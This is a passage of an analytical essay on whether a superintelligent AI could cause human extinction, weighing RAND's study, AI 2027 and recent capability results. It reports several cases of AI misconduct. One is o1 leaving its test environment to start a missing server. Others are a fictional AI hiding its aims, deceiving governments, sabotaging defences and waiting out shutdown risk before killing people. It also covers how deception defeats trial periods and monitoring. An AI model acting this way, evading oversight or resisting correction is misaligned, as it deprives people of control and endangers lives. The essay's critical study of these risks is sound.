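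Arbital gives the usual reply that the draw depends on both players making only moves on the board. An AI that got onto the internet could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its adult opponent in the face. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky draws the same distinction for chess. In "logical" chess, players can do only what the rules allow, while in real chess a player can also bribe the opponent or move the pieces when nobody is looking.

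Some people think that noughts and crosses proves people are safe, and a good reply is that a conflict with humanity would take place in the real world. *Rich domain* explains why it is so hard to prove that people are safe there. A domain is rich, relative to us, if it has too many possible strategies for us to search and we can't easily show that a given goal is out of reach. Domains range in richness from noughts and crosses on paper to the real world.

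But if people can't search all the strategies in a rich domain, they can't confirm that one of them wins any more than they can rule it out. The bribe also seems plausible because we already know that people will hit strangers for money. It persuades us because it shows how the AI would win, using a familiar method that the critic had overlooked.

In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares describes a real example with the same structure. In autumn 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on a hacking exercise in which it had to steal secret files from several servers. The testers had forgotten to start one of the servers, which should have made the exercise impossible. The model got out of the test environment, started the missing server, and got the file from it.

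If the testers had said beforehand that o1 had no way to get that file, they would have been wrong. This is good evidence that people overlook routes, even in a system they built themselves, but it doesn't show that a route always exists. If the testers had forgotten to create the file, o1 would have had no way to get it.

### Whether the claim is preposterous or untestable

In the open letter to Alexander, Pinker calls most of the scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. That may be a fair description of the paperclip scenario, but each scenario is only one way for the general claim to be true, so Pinker would need a reason to think that the others fail too. It would be a reason if people kept proposing scenarios and every one turned out to be hopeless on inspection.

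The strangeness of a prediction is only weak evidence about whether it is true. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most people in 1925 had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, so an accurate description of life today would have sounded absurd to them. But most predictions that sounded absurd in 1925 were wrong.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds that people have often expected technology to destroy civilisation, for instance through overpopulation and mass starvation, and that it hasn't happened. This is a reason for some initial doubt, though, as Palladium acknowledges, the reasoning behind each prediction has to be assessed separately. Also, anyone alive to look back on past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed. And people prevent some disasters by taking the warnings seriously. Soares gives the example of the millennium bug, which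 programmers worked hard to fix before 2000.

The other charge is that nobody can test the claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology. They run Mechanize, a company whose critics say that its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about weaker AIs, so that people can check it before it is too late. They admit that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence.

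They mainly dispute the claim about motive. They compare an AI that behaves well to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The claim about capability is easier to investigate, because we can find out whether someone has access to poison without waiting for them to use it.

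People can't test directly whether an AI could destroy humanity, because they would die if it succeeded. But they can test narrower abilities, much as engineers test samples of steel and calculate how much a bridge can carry, rather than loading it until it collapses. Researchers can test whether an AI can escape from a secure computer, get money, or persuade someone who has been warned about it. Unlike the engineers, though, they have no reliable way to calculate from those results whether the AI could destroy humanity.

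Barnett and colleagues also doubt there will be a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist people and AIs able to kill everyone. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AIs pass through a similar stage, people will see how often the AIs get their way against real opposition, which would provide some of the track record that is missing now.

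Advocates could spoil this test by how they interpret the results. MIRI expects a dangerous AI to hide its abilities, so a failed test might mean that the AI was pretending. That is possible, but if advocates become more confident when an AI passes, they have to become at least slightly less confident when it fails. Otherwise they would have reached the same conclusion without the test.

### What would make the general claim reasonable

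Evidence of many separate routes to the same outcome would help this argument most. Suppose there are twenty routes, each with a 10% chance of being open to an AI. If those chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one route is open (1 − 0.9²⁰), even though a sceptic would be right to doubt each one individually.

The calculation fails if the routes share a requirement. If all twenty need the AI to run its own power supply, and there is only a 10% chance that it could, the chance that at least one would work can't exceed 10%. Adding eighty more routes with the same requirement wouldn't raise that limit. So a long list of routes is less useful than it looks, unless someone has checked what the routes have in common.

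Describing a route that relies on known methods is also more useful than appealing to unknown ones. Karnofsky's argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined* is useful because the huge population of AIs it describes does only what skilled people can already do. The scenario in *AI 2027* and the research organisation RAND's study of particular routes to extinction are also specific enough for critics to check.

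Past inventions are evidence that unknown methods exist. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool their house. They would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Experts make similar mistakes: in 1933, nine years before the first nuclear reactor started up, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

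These cases make it likely that a superintelligence would invent things nobody expects, but they are weaker evidence that it would invent the particular thing it needs. Researchers who look for one thing often find another, and we remember the surprises that worked. Inventors also tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, and none succeeded.

Human carelessness may be the most solid evidence, because it doesn't depend on unknown science. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Many hospitals hadn't installed the update. An AI wouldn't need a new method if it could use known ones that people haven't blocked.

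This evidence shows that an AI could probably break into a lot of computers. But the hospitals were working again within about a week, so the evidence doesn't show that the AI could kill everyone, or even stop people from repairing the damage.

### Who has to prove what

Sceptics usually think that people who predict extinction have to prove their case. A review in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, finds the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven. It treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

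Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build the AI. In The Argument, Piper explains his view with the example of a plane that has a 50% chance of crashing if it takes off. A sensible airline would ground the plane and then let the engineers investigate.

The two views partly answer different questions. Lawfare's reviewer is asking what we should believe, while the airline has to decide what to do. Most passengers would refuse to board even if the chance of a crash were 1%, so the case for caution doesn't need proof that an AI would win. But the airline's 50% estimate still needs a basis, such as a crack in the wing. Similarly, the claim that a superintelligence would easily kill everyone isn't more likely to be true just because wrongly dismissing it would have terrible consequences.

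Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story of what they expect to happen. They say that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful, but a detailed story of survival is as unlikely to come true as a detailed story of extinction, because each added detail makes a story less likely.

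Sceptics who say that an AI couldn't win need to support that claim, because the world is too complicated for anyone to check every route to extinction and rule it out. A child playing noughts and crosses can have an answer to every possible move. A sceptic who can't do the same for an AI's moves could still look for a step that every route to extinction needs, and show that people can block it.

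## From planning to killing: the physical means

An AI that won every contest with people would still need a way to kill them all, and premise 3 is that it would have one. Researchers at RAND, an American organisation famous for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tested this idea in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and tried to disprove it. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to kill people, and they counted a scenario as successful only if every human died.

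### Three routes to extinction

The team studied nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate change to the climate.

An AI would probably fail to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries own. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, which released at least ten thousand times as much energy as all the world's nuclear weapons could. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today, so extinction is physically possible.

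Vermeer and his colleagues did consider engineered disease a plausible route. Natural plagues have always left survivors, but the team thought that someone could probably engineer diseases that killed nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they heard what was happening, though this works only if the disease has not already arrived. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its harbours to keep out influenza, and nobody there died of it. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship land with sick passengers, and about a fifth of the population died.

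Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since survivors could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get factories to produce them on a huge scale without anyone stopping it. Much smaller emissions have gone unnoticed before. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody had been releasing a banned, ozone-destroying gas for about five years. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Detection took years, but the damage built up slowly enough that there was still time to act.

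The researchers refuted their hypothesis by their own test, because two of the three routes could work in principle. But Vermeer says that each would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident. So the study is evidence against both the view that AI could never cause extinction and the view that it would be easy.

RAND's report covers only dangers that people already know about, whereas MIRI expects a superintelligence to invent new ones. In MIRI's scenario, waste heat from the AI's factories makes the Earth uninhabitable, but only after people have lost the ability to interfere, which is the harder step. The AI in RAND's climate route still has to hide what its factories are doing from people who could close them.

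In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need, and says that the attempt would fail if any of them were missing:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

A superintelligence that aimed to destroy humanity would still need the capability to do it. It might well be able to persuade people and keep secrets from the start. But if it existed only as software in its developer's data centre, it would control no chemical plants, and it would stop working if the staff left permanently.

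### The last few thousand people

RAND's team thought that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the human population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only four thousand, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in every two million. Even that might not cause extinction, since fewer than thirty people settled on Pitcairn Island in 1790 and their descendants numbered nearly two hundred by 1856.

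The last survivors would be the hardest to kill, because they would be on remote islands, in polar research stations or on submarines, or would have hidden when they learned an attack was under way. Suppose 10,000 communities have cut themselves off, and an attack has a 99.9% chance of reaching each one. If those chances are independent, the attack would reach all of them only about once in 22,000 attempts (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

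An attacker who could keep searching would do far better. If each search found nine in ten of the remaining communities, six searches would reduce each community's chance of surviving to one in a million. The chance that none of the 10,000 survived would then be about 99%. An AI could keep searching only if its machines kept working without people. If it shut down along with the power grid, it would get only one attempt.

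Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that people who lost control to an AI would probably never regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to kill everyone. It adds that whoever controls a population can easily kill it, even with simple technology, and cites historical genocides as evidence.

Genocides show that a government can murder a large share of a population without advanced weapons. But they needed the help of a great many people, and they left survivors. Nazi Germany murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews before the Allies defeated it. After a complete takeover by an AI, no outside power would be left to stop it, so the Observatory is probably right that extinction would then be possible. But its argument assumes a takeover and doesn't show that an AI could achieve one. An AI with that much control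 would also have little need to kill anyone, as Christiano argued in his reply to Soares.

Survivors therefore matter much more to the claim about extinction than to the claim about takeover. A few thousand people living in the mountains without electricity would keep the species going, but they would be no threat to an AI that controlled the world's factories.

### What an AI needs to keep running

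An AI runs on chips in data centres. The chips need constant electricity, and people run the power stations, mend the cables and replace worn-out parts. If everyone stopped going to work, most power grids would probably fail within days. A nuclear war would be worse for the AI, because it would destroy many of the power stations and data centres directly.

Electricity is a more urgent problem than new chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them from faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, roughly one chip in twelve would develop a fault each year. Even if every fault ruined a chip and nobody replaced any, about half of the chips would still work after seven or eight years, and many such faults disappear after a restart. So an AI with its own solar panels and batteries, and robots to maintain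 them, might last for years without a new chip.

Making new chips would be much harder. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, which come from suppliers in many countries, and those suppliers depend on mines, refineries and machine tools. An AI could use older, simpler chips, but it would still need a large industry to make them, and robots that could repair other robots.

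An AI could also get people to do the work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. It would then need no robots, but it would have to keep those people alive, so it might take over long before it could cause extinction.

An AI that wanted to go on existing would have a strong reason not to kill people until machines could replace them. Advocates of the argument accept this but say it only delays the danger. People are like workers who can't be sacked until they finish training their own replacements. Companies want robots that can run warehouses and factories because they would save money. An AI could do its job well and let people build what it needed, without pushing for it or doing anything suspicious.

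But waiting is risky for the AI. Its developers may retrain it or replace it with a newer model that has different goals, and the longer it waits, the more time they have to discover what it wants. An AI that expected to be shut down next month might attack before it was ready, since it would have little to lose. It might also overestimate how well it could manage alone. In either case the attack would probably fail to kill everyone, but it could kill many people.

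AI's dependence on people doesn't protect them from an AI that doesn't mind shutting down, or from a person who uses AI as a weapon and doesn't care what happens afterwards. But such an attacker would still have to deal with the survivors, and would have no working machines to find them with.

### An AI that waits

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* is the best-known detailed story of an AI that waits before it attacks. In the story, an American company finds signs that its most advanced AI has been hiding its real aims, but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The AI cooperates for more than two years. By 2030 robots can do the work that people used to do, and the AI releases an engineered disease that kills nearly everyone. Drones then kill the few survivors, and the robot economy continues.

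The table separates what the AI achieves by being intelligent from what people give it.

| Step in the story | What intelligence contributes | What people hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027: the company keeps using an AI that it has reason to distrust | Hiding its aims well enough to leave room for doubt | Computers, and permission to continue |
| 2028: the AI spreads through government and business | Good advice, persuasion, and discrediting its opponents | Access to officials, companies and the armed forces |
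| 2028–2029: robot factories multiply | Designing the robots and organising their production | Land, money, existing factories, and exemptions from the usual rules |
| 2029: American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty | Deceiving both governments about what the treaty will do | Authority to negotiate |
| 2030: the attack | Planning it and keeping it secret | The laboratories, robots and drones that they let the AI build |

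Intelligence helps at every step, but the AI couldn't kill everyone without the things in the last column. It can get them without fighting. According to *AI 2027*, the AI easily gets people to use it everywhere because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". They want to get richer and stay ahead of China, and the AI helps them do both.

The race ending of "AI 2027" meets all four of RAND's requirements. The AI has a reason to get rid of people, controls the robots, has kept its plans secret, and can manage without human workers. This makes the story a good answer to the objection that the AI would die with its victims. The drones also kill the survivors, a step that simpler stories tend to leave out. However, "AI 2027" presents the story as only one of many possible futures.

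The timetable for the robots looks optimistic. In the story, production reaches about a million robots a month, of various kinds, by the middle of 2028. By most estimates, manufacturers shipped fewer than twenty thousand humanoid robots in the whole of 2025. The story has companies converting car factories, as they did in the Second World War. American aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944, a sixteenfold increase in five years. Robot production would have to grow faster than that, although AI might help with the designs and the planning. But a slower build-up would only delay the attack, unless people used the time to change course.

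People in the story could also refuse at any step. They could keep the AI out of the army, or insist that humans run the robot factories. *AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the United States slows down and brings in outside oversight. The race ending assumes that people don't refuse and that they can't defend themselves when the attack comes. The programmer Vitalik Buterin disputes the second assumption. The race ending therefore shows how premise 3 could become true if people handed over enough control, but not that intelligence alone would make it true.

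### What AI could do by late 2026

Several of the abilities in this story already exist in weaker forms. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicted that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did, partly because AI was improving so quickly at programming.

AI hacking has advanced very fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack by two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. A model had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. The new simulation had much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, at a median cost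 of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can move through a well-built network by itself, but not that it could do so against skilled defenders trying to remove it.

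An AI that hacks into a system may not gain lasting control of anything physical. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. If an AI broke into a chemical plant's systems, workers there could similarly close a valve or pull out a cable. For premise 3, hacking matters most where the work is already automated and nobody is on site.

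In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models in experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. The models argued for positions on hundreds of political issues. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would move people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. The models were most persuasive when they used many factual claims, but the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to each person added very little.

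Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about single issues, at least in the United States. Hause Lin and colleagues found in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025) that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 election moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

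Effects of this size could decide a close election, and newer models may be more persuasive than the ones tested. But in RAND's scenarios, people must do things for an AI and keep quiet about it, perhaps for years. The experiments only measured what volunteers said after a short conversation. Someone gives up nothing by warming to a tax rise, while a plant engineer who ignores an alarm could lose their job or their life. So the experiments make it plausible that an AI could persuade people to support a policy of building more robots, but they don't show that it could recruit people for an attack.

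AI is also getting better at biology. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described new proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed to attach to five chosen targets, which is a first step in developing many medicines. A laboratory tested 322 designs and found signs of binding in 35 of them (10.9%), including at least one for every target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, compares this with the 19% success rate that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, originally reported. GPT-6.2 relied on specialised models to supply the proteins' chemical sequences and choose which candidates to test.

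The result shows that a general-purpose AI can design biological parts that sometimes work, which few people would have expected five years earlier. It is very weak evidence about engineered disease, because a protein that sticks to a target is far simpler than anything that can spread from person to person. Nine in ten designs also failed, and laboratory tests were needed to find out which.

Controlling robots is the most important of these abilities for premise 3, because an AI that can't replace human workers would lose labour it depends on if it killed them. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which AI models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised ten household and light industrial tasks, five times per task, and then tried every task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It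 never failed at playing tunes on a toy piano or fitting parts onto a cart. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones, but here too the models are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on a two-armed robot that has to do 16 tasks, 30 times each. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* that the success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

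*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. In a trial at working Mercedes-Benz car factories in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the right order, succeeding 96% of the time. However, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind hasn't said how many times the robot tried or how long it took.

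A 96% success rate is useful in a factory, where somebody can pick up a dropped bracket, but it would be a serious problem in a world without people. If a repair took a hundred steps, each with a 96% chance of success, the robot would finish without a mistake less than 2% of the time. It could correct many of its mistakes, but some would break what it was repairing. Sorting brackets is also only one job, while keeping a power station running takes thousands of different ones, many of which come up only when something has gone wrong.

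This protection may not last long. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company whose business is evaluating robot models, combines results from several robot tests into one index. On that index, the best system improved more than ninefold in three months, after improving 2.4 times in the whole year before. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. But it calculates that if the pace since September continued, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year, for about $12 each. Even then, somebody would have to build millions of robots and put them to work in mines, power stations and chip factories. That would take years and a great deal of human cooperation, so people would have plenty of chances to decide which of those places should still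 depend on human workers.

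## Whether humanity would be as defenceless as toddlers

The comparison with toddlers leaves out humanity's defences. Humanity has armies, laboratories and locks, and would also have a great many other AIs by the time anyone built a superintelligence. Toddlers facing a hostile adult would have no police, no tools and no other adults on their side.

### Defenders with AI of their own

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the scenario's race ending gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

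He uses rough numbers to show how such defences could combine against disease. Cleaner air might divide transmission by 4, telling people within hours that they are infected might divide it by another 3, and a stronger immune response might divide it by another 1.5. Together, these measures would divide it by 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so the measures would bring that number down to one or fewer, and the outbreak would stop growing.

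These factors are guesses, and someone designing a disease could take the defences into account. Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks the defences don't have to work perfectly, because an AI already in a powerful position might not risk that position on an attack that would probably partly fail.

Buterin makes a similar argument about computers. If developers have an AI that finds flaws, they can run it before they release a program, leaving far fewer flaws for attackers to find. The scenario has a hundred million superintelligent copies that think thousands of times faster than people, and he says that if they couldn't secure the most important software, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as it is in the scenario. He also wants people to have a slightly weaker AI that works for them and points out when the stronger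 one is manipulating them.

Buterin says the defences depend on three conditions. The leading AI must not control local authorities, be able to hack all their defences at once, or control public debate so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that the race ending has no trustworthy second-strongest AI, because nobody in it learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The leading AIs use their head start to buy up rivals or drive them out of business. They could also pay for many impressive defence projects while neglecting the ones that would stop the AIs.

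The researcher Tom Davidson thinks people might notice such sabotage. They could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and compare the list with the AI's. If the AI had missed a very good idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answers that people would disagree about which projects mattered, so a bad choice would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Davidson's test would probably catch crude sabotage, but it works only where experts can recognise a good idea. A superintelligence might be sabotaging work that no human understands well enough to judge.

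Kokotajlo also concedes that a rival with a trustworthy AI could prepare defences against any particular attack quickly enough, and he suspects that reality would look more like a messy war than the clean strike in his story. He and Buterin therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone would have such an AI, and how far behind it would be.

A trustworthy AI would also have to reach people in time. In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asks where he can find the AI that talks people out of delusions that other AIs have encouraged, and why nobody built it beforehand. Software fixes can also arrive too late. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that defenders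 had already made but that hadn't yet reached users, so the delay in distributing them helped the attacker.

Real defenders have had similar trouble keeping up. Researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws in October 2026 that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes reports that emergency responders were strained, but he takes this as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now fixing things. That reading seems reasonable for one bad month, but it would be less reassuring if the attacker were a superintelligence that could choose when to use every flaw it had found.

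### Rival AIs

An AI that wanted to destroy humanity might also have to overcome AIs with other aims. Hinton relies on this when he tells Zhao that only other AI "mothers" could restrain a rogue one. Even an AI that wasn't friendly to humans would have reason to stop another from seizing the world's factories if it wanted them for itself.

But rivals can make a deal. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, expects several superintelligences that didn't care about people would overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Russia, Prussia and Austria did this to Poland. They distrusted each other, but each preferred a share of Poland to a war over it, and by 1795 they had taken the whole country.

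Someone else in the same discussion suggests that an AI might side with people instead. Three AIs that split the future equally would get a third each, so people could offer one of them 80% for help against the other two. Thane Ruthenis answers that people couldn't enforce the deal, because the winning AI could keep everything. Finnveden also doubts that humanity would credibly offer so much. These are good objections, but the first also applies to a deal among AIs. An AI that came out of the takeover stronger than its partners could cheat them too, unless the AIs could check each other's intentions in a way that people can't.

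Weak states have sometimes survived because their neighbours were rivals. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory to Britain and France in the colonial period but stayed independent, partly because both empires found it useful to have a country between them. Competition among AIs could similarly protect people, but only if the AIs had some use for people or each AI feared what another would do with the resources it took from them.

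AIs may also have less to disagree about than empires did. Abram Demski, a researcher commenting on the same post, argues that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar methods and data, so their AIs might turn out alike. Many copies of one model would not provide independent checks on it.

If the AIs fought each other, people could still die in large numbers, just as two armies can destroy a village that neither cares about. The existence of rival AIs is therefore a better argument against a quick, deliberate extermination than against a catastrophe.

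### Limits that apply to any AI

People can also restrict what an AI can do without the help of anything equally intelligent. A bank clerk who needs a second signature for transfers above £10,000 can't transfer £1 million alone, however intelligent they are. The clerk might persuade a colleague to sign, but the colleague would know why the rule exists.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is a separate species. They argue that people should worry about how much power a system has rather than how intelligent it is, and that engineers already know many ways to restrict power. Engineers can give a system only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that cut it off when it behaves strangely.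 Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that an AI would have to prove itself in minor matters before anyone trusted it with important ones.

Such a trial period would expose an AI that was careless or misunderstood its instructions, but it would be much less useful against one that deliberately behaved well until it had the power it wanted, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They complain that AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics both assume a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely entirely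 on making each model safe or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

Resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, makes collapse and extinction less likely. For example, a hospital that can run for two weeks on generators and paper records will lose fewer patients when its computers fail, whether the cause is a storm, a criminal or a superintelligence. Resilience does less to prevent a takeover, because an AI that people trusted and relied on wouldn't need to damage anything to take control.

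Slow organisations also help both sides. They make an AI wait longer for robots that could replace people, but they leave old software flaws unfixed for longer, as happened in the hospitals that WannaCry disrupted.

The main difficulty with limits is that people often gain by removing them. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a fall of nearly 1,000 points in the Dow Jones share index, most of it within minutes. The market recovered most of the loss that afternoon. American regulators then required exchanges to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved too far too quickly. Firms lost little from these short pauses, and they went on giving more of their trading to machines. Governments could lose far more by keeping AI out of weapons design or military planning, because one that refused to use it might fall behind one that didn't.

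In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) is broadly sympathetic to sceptics such as Narayanan. But he says their arguments show at most that AI will advance more slowly, and become less powerful, than those giving the warnings expect. If he is right, slow adoption and limits on access would give people more time to prepare, but they would still have to decide how much power to hand over as AI improved.

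### How far ahead the leading AI is

All of these defences get weaker as the strongest AI pulls further ahead of the others. An AI working for the defenders has to understand what the strongest AI is doing, and a rival has to be strong enough to restrain it. People who enforce limits may need another AI to tell them when the limits are failing. *My response to AI 2027* accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

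Researchers can measure part of this gap by comparing closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first public closed model to match the best open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

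The gap is wider for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on an index of cybersecurity skill kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, the one that attacked Firefox. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 and the two leading closed models scored 171, but they caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

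The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the institute's earlier tests. In 2025 open models were usually six to ten months behind the frontier. By the summer of 2026 the gap had narrowed to about four months on short hacking tasks and just under seven on attacks against simulated networks.

| What is compared | Date | Gap | Source |
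|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model and best closed models, general ability | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open model and best closed models, general ability | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open model and best closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Best open model and best closed models, short hacking tasks | Summer 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
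| Best open model and best closed models, simulated networks | Summer 2026 | Just under 7 months | AISI |

The leading companies' models are closer to each other in ability. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Google's best model scored 166 on Epoch's index of general ability, while the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169. So each company seems able to match the others' public models within months.

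But these figures cover only models available outside the companies. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the strongest AI could be further ahead than the table shows. Two countries with equally good models could also run very different numbers of copies if one has much more computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

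AISI describes the months-long gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good open model. This requires the leading AI to be on the defenders' side, because if it is the attacker, it has those months as a head start.

### When a lead of months matters

A few months' lead could matter enormously if AI speeds up AI research, though it would hardly matter in a slow-moving field. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead gets further ahead.

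If some measure of ability doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead scores 2^(L/d) times as high as the follower. The length of software tasks that AI can complete used to double about every seven months, but Williams reports that it has doubled about every three to four months since 2024. At the older rate, a leader six months ahead could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower could. At a doubling time of three and a half months, the same lead means tasks about 3.3 times as long, and at one month it would mean tasks 64 times as long.

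There is some evidence that this acceleration has begun. METR spent eleven weeks researching its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further in the next year.

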